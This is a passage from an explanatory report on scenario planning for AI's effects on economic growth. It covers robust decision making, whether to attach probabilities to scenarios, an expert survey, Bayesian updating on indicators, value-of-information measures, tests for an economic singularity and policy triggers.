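*Scenario discovery*, an online guide, lists examples from climate policy and water management. Applications to AI policy or to AI and growth are hard to find. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, says AI governance has overlooked this sort of modelling. It suggests building a shared model that think tanks could adapt, for example to test their plans against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It also warns that think tanks using versions of the same model might all miss the same problems.

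In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) selected ten techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, including scenario analysis and cross-impact analysis but not robust decision making. Some people who work on AI policy do know of the method, since *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) share this method's aim in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the US should prioritise measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible.

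The gap probably exists partly because AI policy has no equivalent of the trusted model that the Colorado planners already had. This is less of an obstacle for growth than it was, because Korinek and colleagues' model is public. They ran it on thousands of survey answers, which is much of the computation the method needs. An analyst would still have to add a policy, set a goal and record when the policy misses it.

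In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert studied whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for cleaner technology. Their model simulated producers who learned about new technologies from one another and decided whether to adopt them. They varied the model's 30 uncertain inputs and selected 1,611 very different futures. All matched economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, but their mid-twenty-first-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. The combination was robust both by its worst regret and by the number of futures in which its regret was low. A ministry could ask much the same question about subsidies for AI adoption.

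### What a model leaves out

Running a model 10,000 times doesn't correct for what it leaves out. In the tax-cut example, the tax cut looks safest when m, d and a are all high. But the model by Korinek and colleagues leaves out the weak demand that cancels most of the growth in Transformation Economy, so none of its runs would show that danger. The ministry might conclude that the tax cut is safest in the conditions where it would do the most damage, and the large number of runs could make the ministry more confident in that mistake.

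The choice of ranges is open to a similar criticism. In *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objects that the choice of worst cases is arbitrary. The respondent concedes the point but notes that researchers have developed methods for selecting relevant scenarios. This only partly answers the objection, because scenario discovery can only select from ranges that someone has already chosen.

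Robust decision making depends on the model and inputs people choose, but other methods share this weakness, and it is often harder to see in them. A forecast also depends on a model, and a two-by-two matrix leaves out anything its creators didn't consider. Robust decision making at least requires people to write down their inputs and ranges, so a critic can add to the list and run the test again. It also doesn't require everyone to agree on one model. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, expects both experts and decision-makers to be surprised, and recommends using several models, continuing to learn, and involving the people the decision affects.

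For the ministry, this means testing the tax cut again in a model where unemployment reduces demand. If the policy fails in either model under plausible conditions, the ministry has found a danger worth guarding against. Passing both tests is weaker evidence, because both models could omit the same factor. The ministry should therefore publish the models and ranges it used along with any claim that its policy is robust. It should also still test the policy against three years of low revenue without specifying a cause.

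## Deciding whether to attach probabilities

Testing a tax cut across thousands of futures shows when it would fail, but the finance ministry still has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. Planners disagree about whether to put a number on that judgement. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its five UK scenarios, and Korinek and colleagues give none for the three in their Anthropic Institute paper. But Karger and colleagues asked 560 people how likely each of three AI scenarios was.

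### Reasons to leave them out

Under deep uncertainty, planners have no agreed model for calculating probabilities. A figure such as 15% for the Take-Off scenario would mostly reflect whom the planners had asked, but readers might trust it as much as an official flood-risk estimate.

Attaching probabilities can also distract people from planning for a scenario. A minister who hears that mass unemployment has a 10% chance may stop listening. Participants in a workshop on how the benefits system would cope may spend the afternoon arguing about whether the chance is 10% or 15%.

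Attaching probabilities is also technically difficult because a scenario that specifies everything exactly has almost no chance of coming true. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, for example, gives each driver a single exact value. A probability makes sense only for a range of futures, such as all those closer to this scenario than to the other two. The UK scenarios are harder to assign probabilities to because the Government Office for Science expects the future to include elements of all five.

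A scenario's probability also depends on how people respond to it. If a government reads that mass unemployment has a 30% chance and acts to prevent it, the figure no longer applies. The UK scenarios leave out UK policy, so giving them probabilities would require an assumption about that policy.

### Reasons to give them

Readers weight scenarios even when the planner attaches no probabilities to them. Three of the ministry's four scenarios have fast AI progress, so an official who gives all four equal attention is in effect assuming a 75% chance of it. If the ministry merged two of the fast scenarios, that figure would fall to 67%, even though the outlook for AI had not changed.

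Spending decisions imply probabilities as well. Suppose preparing the benefits system for mass unemployment would cost the ministry £1 billion and save £20 billion if mass unemployment came. The preparation is worthwhile on average if the chance of mass unemployment is above 5%. If the ministry declines to pay, it is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never states one.

The 5% is a break-even probability, and calculating it can settle an argument with little work. An official who puts the chance at 10% and one who puts it at 40% should both support the spending, because both estimates are above 5%. Their disagreement would matter only if the preparation cost more. At £5 billion, for example, the break-even probability would be 25%, which falls between their estimates.

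### The precedent from climate science

Climate researchers argued about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios 25 years ago. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It presented them as equally sound and gave no probabilities. Its next assessment used the scenarios to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100.

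The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that policymakers needed to know how likely the different outcomes were. A government might respond very differently to a 20% chance of 5.8°C of warming than to a 1% chance. If experts did not estimate the odds, Schneider argued, people who knew less would do so instead.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, whereas future emissions depend on social choices people have not yet made. They also feared that experts' guesses would hide the uncertainty instead of describing it.

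Other researchers soon supplied their own weights. In 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C. That range depended partly on how many high and low scenarios the panel happened to include. Many researchers later described RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in 2020 because such high emissions had become increasingly implausible.

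Schneider was right about how readers would behave, but expert probabilities might still have been inaccurate. Experts in 2001 could easily have missed both the surge in Chinese coal use over the next decade and the later collapse in the price of solar panels. AI's effect on growth depends on human choices even more than emissions do, which strengthens Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument. However, a probability can also express someone's confidence about a one-off event, and the ministry has to act on such beliefs whether or not it puts numbers on them. A sensible compromise is for a body like the Government Office for Science to publish scenarios without probabilities, since departments will use them for many different decisions. Each department can then add its own probabilities when it has money to commit.

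### A survey that asked for numbers

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They report results from five groups: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. They reweighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited, but people willing to spend eight hours on a survey might still differ from the rest in ways the reweighting could not correct.

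Respondents imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing which of three descriptions best matched what AI could do by then:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
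- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or even days.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The descriptions did not specify how widely people would use AI, so respondents had to judge that themselves. The table gives each group's average probabilities and its median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth between the start of 2025 and the start of 2030. The two AI groups appear together, as in most of the published results.

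| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth, all things considered | Growth if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% |

The probability given to slow progress already looks too high, because the best models could do about half of METR's 12-hour software tasks by the time the survey closed. METR's tasks are not the same as freelance jobs, and the scenarios also cover robots and creative work, but the software part of the slow scenario leaves little room for four more years of progress. Economists on a separate panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, twice the median in the main survey, but their growth forecasts were much the same as the main survey's.

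The most surprising result is how little growth people expect from extremely capable AI. If the US economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, the GDP gains in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios imply average annual growth over the same five years of about 3.6% in the substantial scenario and about 7.9% in the extreme one. The median economist therefore expects less growth from AI that surpasses people at most tasks than the model produces when AI affects 30% of work. Even for 2045–2049, the median economist forecasts growth of only 3.5% a year under rapid progress.

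In their written explanations, the economists cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, ageing populations and trade wars, according to Karger and colleagues' summary. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to emphasise scientific breakthroughs instead. The reasons for expecting slower growth are strongest for the years before 2030 and weaker for the late 2040s, when firms would have had 15 years or more to reorganise around AI.

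### Checking that the forecasts add up

By the law of total probability, a person's average forecast should equal the average forecast under each scenario, weighted by the scenario's probability. The median economist expects growth of 2.0% if progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. The calculation is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47,

which agrees with the 2.5% that economists forecast overall.

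They could have been consistent without this match, because the law applies to averages and these figures are medians. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% growth a 60% chance and 10% growth a 40% chance. The average is 5.2%, but the median is 2%, since that figure has more than half the probability. A ministry that budgeted using this median would make no allowance for the 40% chance of a boom. The economist with the median answer may also differ between scenarios, so a match between the group's medians doesn't show that each person's answers are consistent. Karger and colleagues checked that separately and asked experts with inconsistent answers to reconsider them.

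By the same calculation, the weights have little effect on the economists' central forecast. If the ministry doubled the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 28% and lowered the chance of slow progress by the same amount, expected growth would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. Even if rapid progress were certain, the forecast would rise only from 2.5% to 3.3%. For someone who expects 15% growth under rapid progress, the same doubling would add about 1.8 points. It is therefore worth checking how much the scenarios' expected outcomes differ before arguing about the weights.

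### What the experts disagree about

Economists are least sure how fast the economy would grow if AI progress were rapid. Karger and colleagues combined individual economists' forecasts into one distribution for each case. Under rapid progress, the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 1.2% to 6.4% growth a year, compared with 0.7% to 4.6% when economists take all scenarios into account. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.98 percentage points under rapid progress and 1.36 in the slow and moderate scenarios together.

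To find out where this spread comes from, Karger and colleagues used the law of total variance. If Y is growth and S is the scenario,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average spread of growth within each scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. Each term can also be split into individual economists' uncertainty and the differences between economists. The results for growth up to 2030 are as follows.

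| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Differences between economists over growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Differences between economists over which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement over growth at a given level of AI (16.1%) is therefore far larger than disagreement over the level itself (0.3%). A simpler calculation shows the same pattern, with a smaller gap. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%, and the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%. Moving from the pessimistic end of both ranges (60% slow, 7% rapid) to the optimistic end (17% slow, 20% rapid) raises expected growth by about 0.35 percentage points. Keeping the scenario probabilities at their averages and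 instead moving the growth forecast for each scenario from the bottom to the top of its middle-half range raises expected growth by about 0.87 points.

But not all of this disagreement is about AI. The middle half of economists' growth forecasts under slow progress runs from 1.5% to 2.2%, and much of that spread probably reflects different views on things like population and trade. About two thirds of the 16.1% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people could read the same scenario differently, for example by imagining better or worse robots. Their evidence shows that economists disagree more about growth at a given level of AI than about which level AI will reach, but it is weaker evidence of how much they disagree about AI's own effect on growth.

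Cunningham listed published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion, writing that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought the pace of AI progress explained more of the gap than AI's current impact, the speed of adoption and the ease of replacing human services did. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* likewise begins explaining the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek with the question of which work AI can do.

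Both findings could be correct, because they concern different people. The two highest forecasts on Cunningham's list assume that AI can do nearly everything. Few survey respondents hold such extreme views, and Karger and colleagues accept that their rapid scenario may not capture the fastest progress that some people in the industry expect. They also suggest that the historical growth figures on the survey page may have pulled answers towards past growth rates. Still, if economists disagreed mainly about capability, those who all assumed very capable AI should have given similar forecasts. Their forecasts spread out instead, which is good evidence that Cunningham's view doesn't describe economists in general.

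Scenarios that differ only in the pace of AI progress would therefore miss most of the disagreement. The ministry would learn more from several scenarios with the same highly capable AI but different adoption rates, savings per task and rates of job creation. It also needs a range of growth rates for each scenario, because differences between the scenarios' average growth rates account for only about 5% of the variance in the economists' forecasts. A single figure for each scenario would hide nearly all of the economists' uncertainty.

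### How scenarios distort probabilities

A detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, although every added detail can only make it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives the suspension a cause, which makes it easier to imagine.

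Scenario writers deliberately explain what causes an outcome. An official who has read that AI agents replaced call-centre staff and then accountants, and that shops closed as households cut back, may well give mass unemployment a higher probability than a colleague who has read only "mass unemployment by 2032".

Splitting a future into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, also tends to raise its estimated probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students put the chance that an American death had a natural cause at 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Unpacking unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%. The true figures were about 92% and 8%, so unpacking improved the estimate for natural causes but made the one for unnatural causes much worse.

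Philip Tetlock, one of Karger's co-authors, found the same problem in scenario exercises. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes how experts who had worked through detailed futures for countries such as Canada and Japan gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among more open-minded experts, who could more easily imagine how each story might come true. Scenario planning is meant to encourage this kind of imagination, which helps a ministry that has never considered mass unemployment but is poor preparation for estimating how likely mass unemployment is.

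### Working rules for eliciting weights

The ministry should calculate the break-even probability before it asks anyone to estimate probabilities, because it may find that every plausible estimate leads to the same decision. If it does need estimates, it has to define the scenarios so that they exclude one another and cover every case. Its current four leave out some cases, such as slow AI progress with wide adoption, or mass unemployment with strong demand.

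Karger and colleagues handled this by asking which description would fit best. A short series of yes-or-no questions also works if each has a date and a threshold. The answers below come from one imaginary official.

| Question about 2032 | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Can AI agents reliably run month-long office projects? | 70% |
| If so, do firms use AI for over 40% of the tasks it can do? | 60% |
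| If so, is unemployment above 8%? | 30% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives mass unemployment a 12.6% chance. Wide use with lower unemployment has a 29.4% chance, capable AI with limited use 28%, and less capable AI the remaining 30%. The four probabilities add up to 100% because each later question splits one branch of the previous one.

As a check, the ministry can later ask the official for each of the four probabilities directly. The answers might be 25% for mass unemployment and 40%, 30% and 35% for the others, or 130% in total. Scaling them down to total 100% would give mass unemployment 19%. If the break-even probability is 5%, the difference between 13% and 19% does not matter. If it is 15%, the official should try to explain the gap before the ministry spends any money.

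People should give their first estimates privately, before they read the full stories or see anyone else's numbers. Respondents in the Karger survey could see that an earlier panel had given the moderate scenario an average probability of 48%, and the economists then gave it 47% on average. The similarity could be a coincidence, but withholding the earlier figure would have avoided the doubt.

The ministry should record the date and policy assumptions of each estimate, because it will have to update the weights as evidence arrives. It should also keep the individual answers, so that it can test the decision with each person's weights instead of an average. If preparing the benefits system is the better choice under 18 of 20 officials' weights, the ministry should ask the other two what they think everyone else has missed. It can then probably go ahead without agreeing on a single probability.

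## Choosing indicators and updating on them

The weights a ministry gives its scenarios can go out of date within months, so it should decide in advance what evidence would change them. An indicator is a measurable quantity or event whose value is more likely under some scenarios than others. Many popular statistics do not meet this definition. For example, if the number of people who have tried a chatbot would keep rising in every scenario, a rise does not help the ministry judge which scenario it is in.

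### How a sign changes the weights

Suppose the finance ministry starts from the economists' average weights in the Karger survey and watches whether the largest technology companies raise their capital spending by at least half in 2027. It assumes the chance of such a rise is 0.2 if progress is slow, 0.5 if moderate and 0.8 if rapid. Under Bayes' rule, the ministry multiplies each weight by the matching likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the new weights add up to 100%.

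| Scenario | Starting weight | Likelihood of the sign | Product | Weight if it appears | Weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 0.2 | 0.078 | 18% | 54% |
| Moderate | 47% | 0.5 | 0.235 | 55% | 41% |
| Rapid | 14% | 0.8 | 0.112 | 26% | 5% |

The products add up to 0.425, the overall chance of seeing the sign. If spending doesn't rise by half, the ministry should lower its estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 5%. People often forget to update when a sign fails to appear, because no event prompts them to.

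When a sign appears, how far the weights move depends only on the ratios between its likelihoods in the different scenarios. A year of ordinary productivity growth might have likelihoods of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three scenarios. Observing it would move the weights to about 41%, 47% and 12%, a change too small to justify a meeting.

A second sign with the same likelihoods as the first would raise the chance of rapid progress from 26% to 40%, but only if the two signs are independent within each scenario. Orders for AI chips and spending on data centres are not independent in this way, because companies buy the chips to put in the data centres, so a ministry that counted both would update twice on much the same fact.

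Using the economists' median growth rate for each scenario, the update also raises expected growth only from about 2.5% to 2.7% a year. Since economists disagree mainly about the effects of a given level of AI, the ministry should spend most of its monitoring budget on tracking how firms use AI and what they gain from it.

### Which questions are worth asking

An ideal indicator would change the planner's mind a lot and also have a fair chance of doing so. *Value of information* combines the two in one number. Let U be the outcome the planner cares about and c the event that serves as an indicator. Then

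VOI = P(c) · D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) · D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where

D(q, p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an opinion has moved from p to q and is zero if the planner learns nothing. The value of information (VOI) can be at most −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p = P(U). Dividing the VOI by this maximum gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the planner expects the indicator to remove.

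On average, the spending sign removes about 12% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress will be rapid. A dramatic event with likelihoods of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 would move the weights exactly as far if it happened, but it has only a 4% chance of happening, so on average it removes only 0.6% of the uncertainty. Workshops tend to produce indicators based on dramatic, unlikely events like this one.

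*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used the measure to look for early signs of an AI catastrophe. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event, usually by about 2030 and with at least a 10% chance of happening, that would change that estimate a lot. They did the same for later dates, building up a small tree of events. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

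Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions and about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. The final comparison included 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. Among questions that will resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time. Among questions that will resolve later, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

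The interview questions' ninefold advantage is small in absolute terms. For 2030, the average interview question removed roughly 1% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with roughly 0.1% for the average popular question. The best interview question for 2030 asks whether AI systems will stop large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. It removed 3.6%, and one person's strong opinion contributed heavily to its top ranking.

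With only eight forecasters, these results could easily change if the study were repeated. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because the same eight people had helped pick the shortlist by saying which questions they found informative, whereas the researchers chose the rival questions for their popularity. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the questions start to resolve.

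People can disagree about even the direction of an update. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, experts thought a warning incident would make extinction more likely. This surprised a reader of the institute's summary, who thought such an incident might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another study, a group that included some of the same experts expected the risk to fall after incidents that killed many people.

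This work aimed to forecast extinction, so a finance ministry should copy its method rather than its questions. The question of whether AI will handle a sizeable part of large companies' purchasing by 2030 without direct human involvement reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by just 0.02%, but it could be among the best questions for forecasting growth. The question of whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years until 2030 was fairly informative about extinction and would probably be informative about growth too.

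The full process is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Software may help write the questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post, describes a session at a 2023 conference in which participants judged questions without knowing who had written them. On average, they found questions from a specially trained GPT-3.5 more informative than their own, though the test was very small. The post also explains why colleagues may never agree on one list of questions. Someone who thinks mainly in terms of "competent institutions" will find two questions about government redundant, while someone who thinks about each crisis separately will want both.

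### Indicators for growth, from earliest to latest

Capability should move first, because firms can't use AI systems that don't yet exist, and the effects on national income should come last. The order in between is less certain, but a reasonable one is AI's share in AI research, investment, adoption by firms, employment, productivity and then capital's share of income.

The most useful measure of capability has been the length of task that AI can complete half the time, but it is nearing the limit of what current tasks can measure. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours (two working days) or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The OECD paper's Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios end in 2030 at two days and 24 days respectively, so METR's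 current tasks can't reliably measure most of the range between them. Tests with a maximum score, such as the MMMU test that the World Economic Forum used, have the same problem once the best models approach that maximum.

The share of AI research done by AI matters because it could give early warning of self-amplifying progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anyone who expected slow progress should take a rise like that seriously. But Anthropic chose the definition, used its own models to make the ratings, and gains when people believe that AI is advancing quickly. Outsiders have no comparable series for its competitors. Until independent evaluators can repeat the measurement at several companies, the ministry should probably give it a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than it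 would if it took the figures at face value.

Investment is easier to verify, since listed companies publish it. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. These plans reflect the companies' expectations, which may be wrong. A surge in spending is likely before either a boom or a crash, so it is a better indicator of the pace of AI progress than of whether growth will follow. It also makes GDP a less reliable indicator, since data-centre construction counts as output. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, notes that AI spending has been strong in the US while other parts of GDP have been weak. He doubts that AI spending was the only thing that kept the country out of recession in 2025, but thinks that could become true.

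To measure adoption, most people quote the Census Bureau's survey of American firms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, and new wording can change the figure even when firms' behavior stays the same. This share also doesn't measure how much firms use AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that 36% of people used the technology by the end of 2025, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it daily. In mid-2025, generative AI was involved in 5.7% of working hours, up from 4.1% in late 2024.

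That last series is closer to what growth depends on, but it doesn't measure how much work AI does. An hour in which an employee asks a chatbot one question counts towards it, even though AI did little of that hour's work. In the Anthropic Institute's model, AI performs 4% of all work by 2030 in the modest scenario. A planner who treated 5.7% of hours as 5.7% of work would conclude that the economy had already passed that level in 2025, but the model's starting values imply that AI did only about 1.4% of work in mid-2026.

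The earliest sign in employment may come from young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers, though they see no widespread displacement. The total unemployment rate is a poor indicator because recessions also affect it. The gap between wages in cognitive occupations and wages in all others is a better indicator, since an ordinary recession affects both groups. In Korinek and colleagues' model, wages in other occupations move ahead of cognitive wages by 2030, relative to a world without AI, by 0.7 percentage points in the modest scenario, 6 in the substantial one and 45 in the extreme one. Average wages differ far less between scenarios.

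Another useful indicator would be how often AI replaces a worker instead of assisting one. Korinek and colleagues report that about half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, and about three quarters does when firms connect Claude to their own software. The first figure matches the modest scenario and the second matches the substantial one. The mix of the two kinds of use may therefore be worth tracking, although it describes only one company's customers.

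Productivity is closer to what the ministry wants to know, but statisticians publish it late and then revise it. In early 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that an AI productivity take-off was finally visible, estimating that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. His evidence included a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Because output changed little, the lower job count raised measured productivity, so much of the apparent take-off depended on the revision. As of July, the tracker run by Brynjolfsson's own lab at Stanford still showed no break in labour productivity growth.

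### Tests for a growth singularity

Economists have also looked for signs of an economic singularity. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined this as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI feed on one another. He concluded that the singularity was not near, both in that paper and in the final version, published in a journal in 2021.

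His tests are based on whether people spend a larger or smaller share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. If machines can easily replace labour, the share rises until the fastest-improving part of the economy makes up most of it, and overall growth speeds up. If they can't, the share falls and the slower-improving activities become bottlenecks.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of the six tests and adds measures such as interest rates and electricity generation. The table's results for Nordhaus come from a draft of his paper with data up to about 2014.

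| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | In the Stanford tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | No, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Weakly positive | Yes |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Negative | No, it might do the opposite |
| Information capital's share of capital rises | Weakly positive | Yes |
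| Official statistics miss more and more productivity growth | Negative | No, hard to measure |

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trends and found that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away. This is decent evidence that no singularity was under way in 2014, but much weaker evidence about when one might start, because extending a slow trend can't show an acceleration that hasn't begun. One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted the tests as evidence against a singularity soon. He thought economic arguments alone would probably put the chance of one by 2100 under 50%, but he still saw a meaningful chance of one soon.

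Theorists disagree about which way some indicators should move. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, which would raise the ratio of capital to output. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects each unit of capital to produce more, which would lower it. Nordhaus's draft also predicts that real interest rates will fall to zero as growth accelerates, because capital becomes so plentiful. The lab expects them to rise, partly because people who expect to be much richer see less reason to save. A planner who doesn't know which way an indicator should move should leave it out, even if the data are easy to find.

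In July 2026, the lab rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and it saw no decisive evidence overall.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and similar equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
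| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its supply chain |

To produce these ratings, the lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019 and simulates the values it would expect if the series had stayed at its 2010 level. A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild. If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the 12 series would still rate mild or above by chance. Six did, but three of those measure overlapping parts of the growing weight of computers and software in the capital stock.

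The strong ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. The lab notes that both series are continuing a historical upward trend. Because the test compares them with their 2010 level, a series that has kept rising at the same pace as before modern AI can count as strong evidence. The lab chose this approach deliberately because it considers a persistent trend informative. But capital's share would probably have kept rising in a world with modest AI too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The neutral results for output and productivity are more informative so far, though they mainly rule out a transformation that is already well advanced.

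Ratings with cut-offs can also exaggerate small movements. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab raised its rating for real interest rates from neutral in its earlier edition to mild in the July edition. The accompanying note, which describes rates as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range, did not change.

### Why quiet data fit every scenario

The labour market has changed little so far, even though measured AI use has grown quickly. Korinek and colleagues point out that both the modest scenario and the very beginning of a more extreme one would look like this. Because their three scenarios barely diverge before 2028, the data cannot yet rule any of them out.

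Their published inputs are enough to estimate when the scenarios would diverge on each indicator. The table uses their S-shaped curves for AI's reach and diffusion, and the earlier approximation for TFP without the small gain from extra ideas. Each cell gives the modest, substantial and extreme values in that order.

| Start of | Share of all work done with AI | Rise in TFP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
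| 2027 | 1.6%, 2.0%, 2.6% | 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.8% |
| 2028 | 2.2%, 3.9%, 7.5% | 0.4%, 0.9%, 2.7% |
| 2029 | 3.0%, 7.1%, 17% | 0.5%, 1.8%, 7.1% |
| 2030 | 4%, 12%, 30% | 0.7%, 3.2%, 14% |

At the start of 2027, the scenarios differ by half a percentage point of productivity, which ordinary fluctuations and revisions could easily hide. A year later, the extreme scenario should be visible in good data, even though it has had less than a fifth of its eventual effect. The modest and substantial scenarios are still only half a point apart, but AI's share of work is nearly twice as high in the substantial one. A careful survey of how much work people do with AI could therefore distinguish the two a year or more before productivity figures do.

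Calm productivity figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against a boom, but calm figures for 2028 would be strong evidence against the extreme scenario. It would help if people who expect extreme change and people who don't wrote down now what they think the data will show in each of the next three years, because both sides will find it easy to explain away a surprise afterwards.

### Setting triggers

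A trigger is an indicator value, fixed in advance, at which a planned action starts. Fixing the value in advance stops officials from moving it whenever action looks inconvenient. The manager in the Colorado River study followed triggers, starting the next water project when reservoirs fell below a set level.

Haasnoot and co-authors (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, built a planning method around this idea and illustrated it with water management in the Rhine delta. For each possible action, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goals. Those conditions arrive early in a fast scenario and may never arrive in a slow one. The planners then map the actions they could switch to at each of these points and the later actions that each switch would rule out. They take the first steps, watch the indicators, and switch to another action when an indicator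 reaches a trigger.

The threshold has to be low enough for the action to take effect in time. Suppose the finance ministry needs 18 months to prepare the benefits system for mass unemployment, and wants it ready by the start of 2029 in case the extreme scenario comes true. It would have to begin in mid-2027, when AI does only about 4.5% of all work in that scenario. In the substantial scenario, AI would reach the same threshold in spring 2028, but this would be a false alarm because unemployment is still only 4.6% in 2030. If the ministry instead waited until AI did 10% of all work, the system would be ready about ten months late in the extreme scenario.

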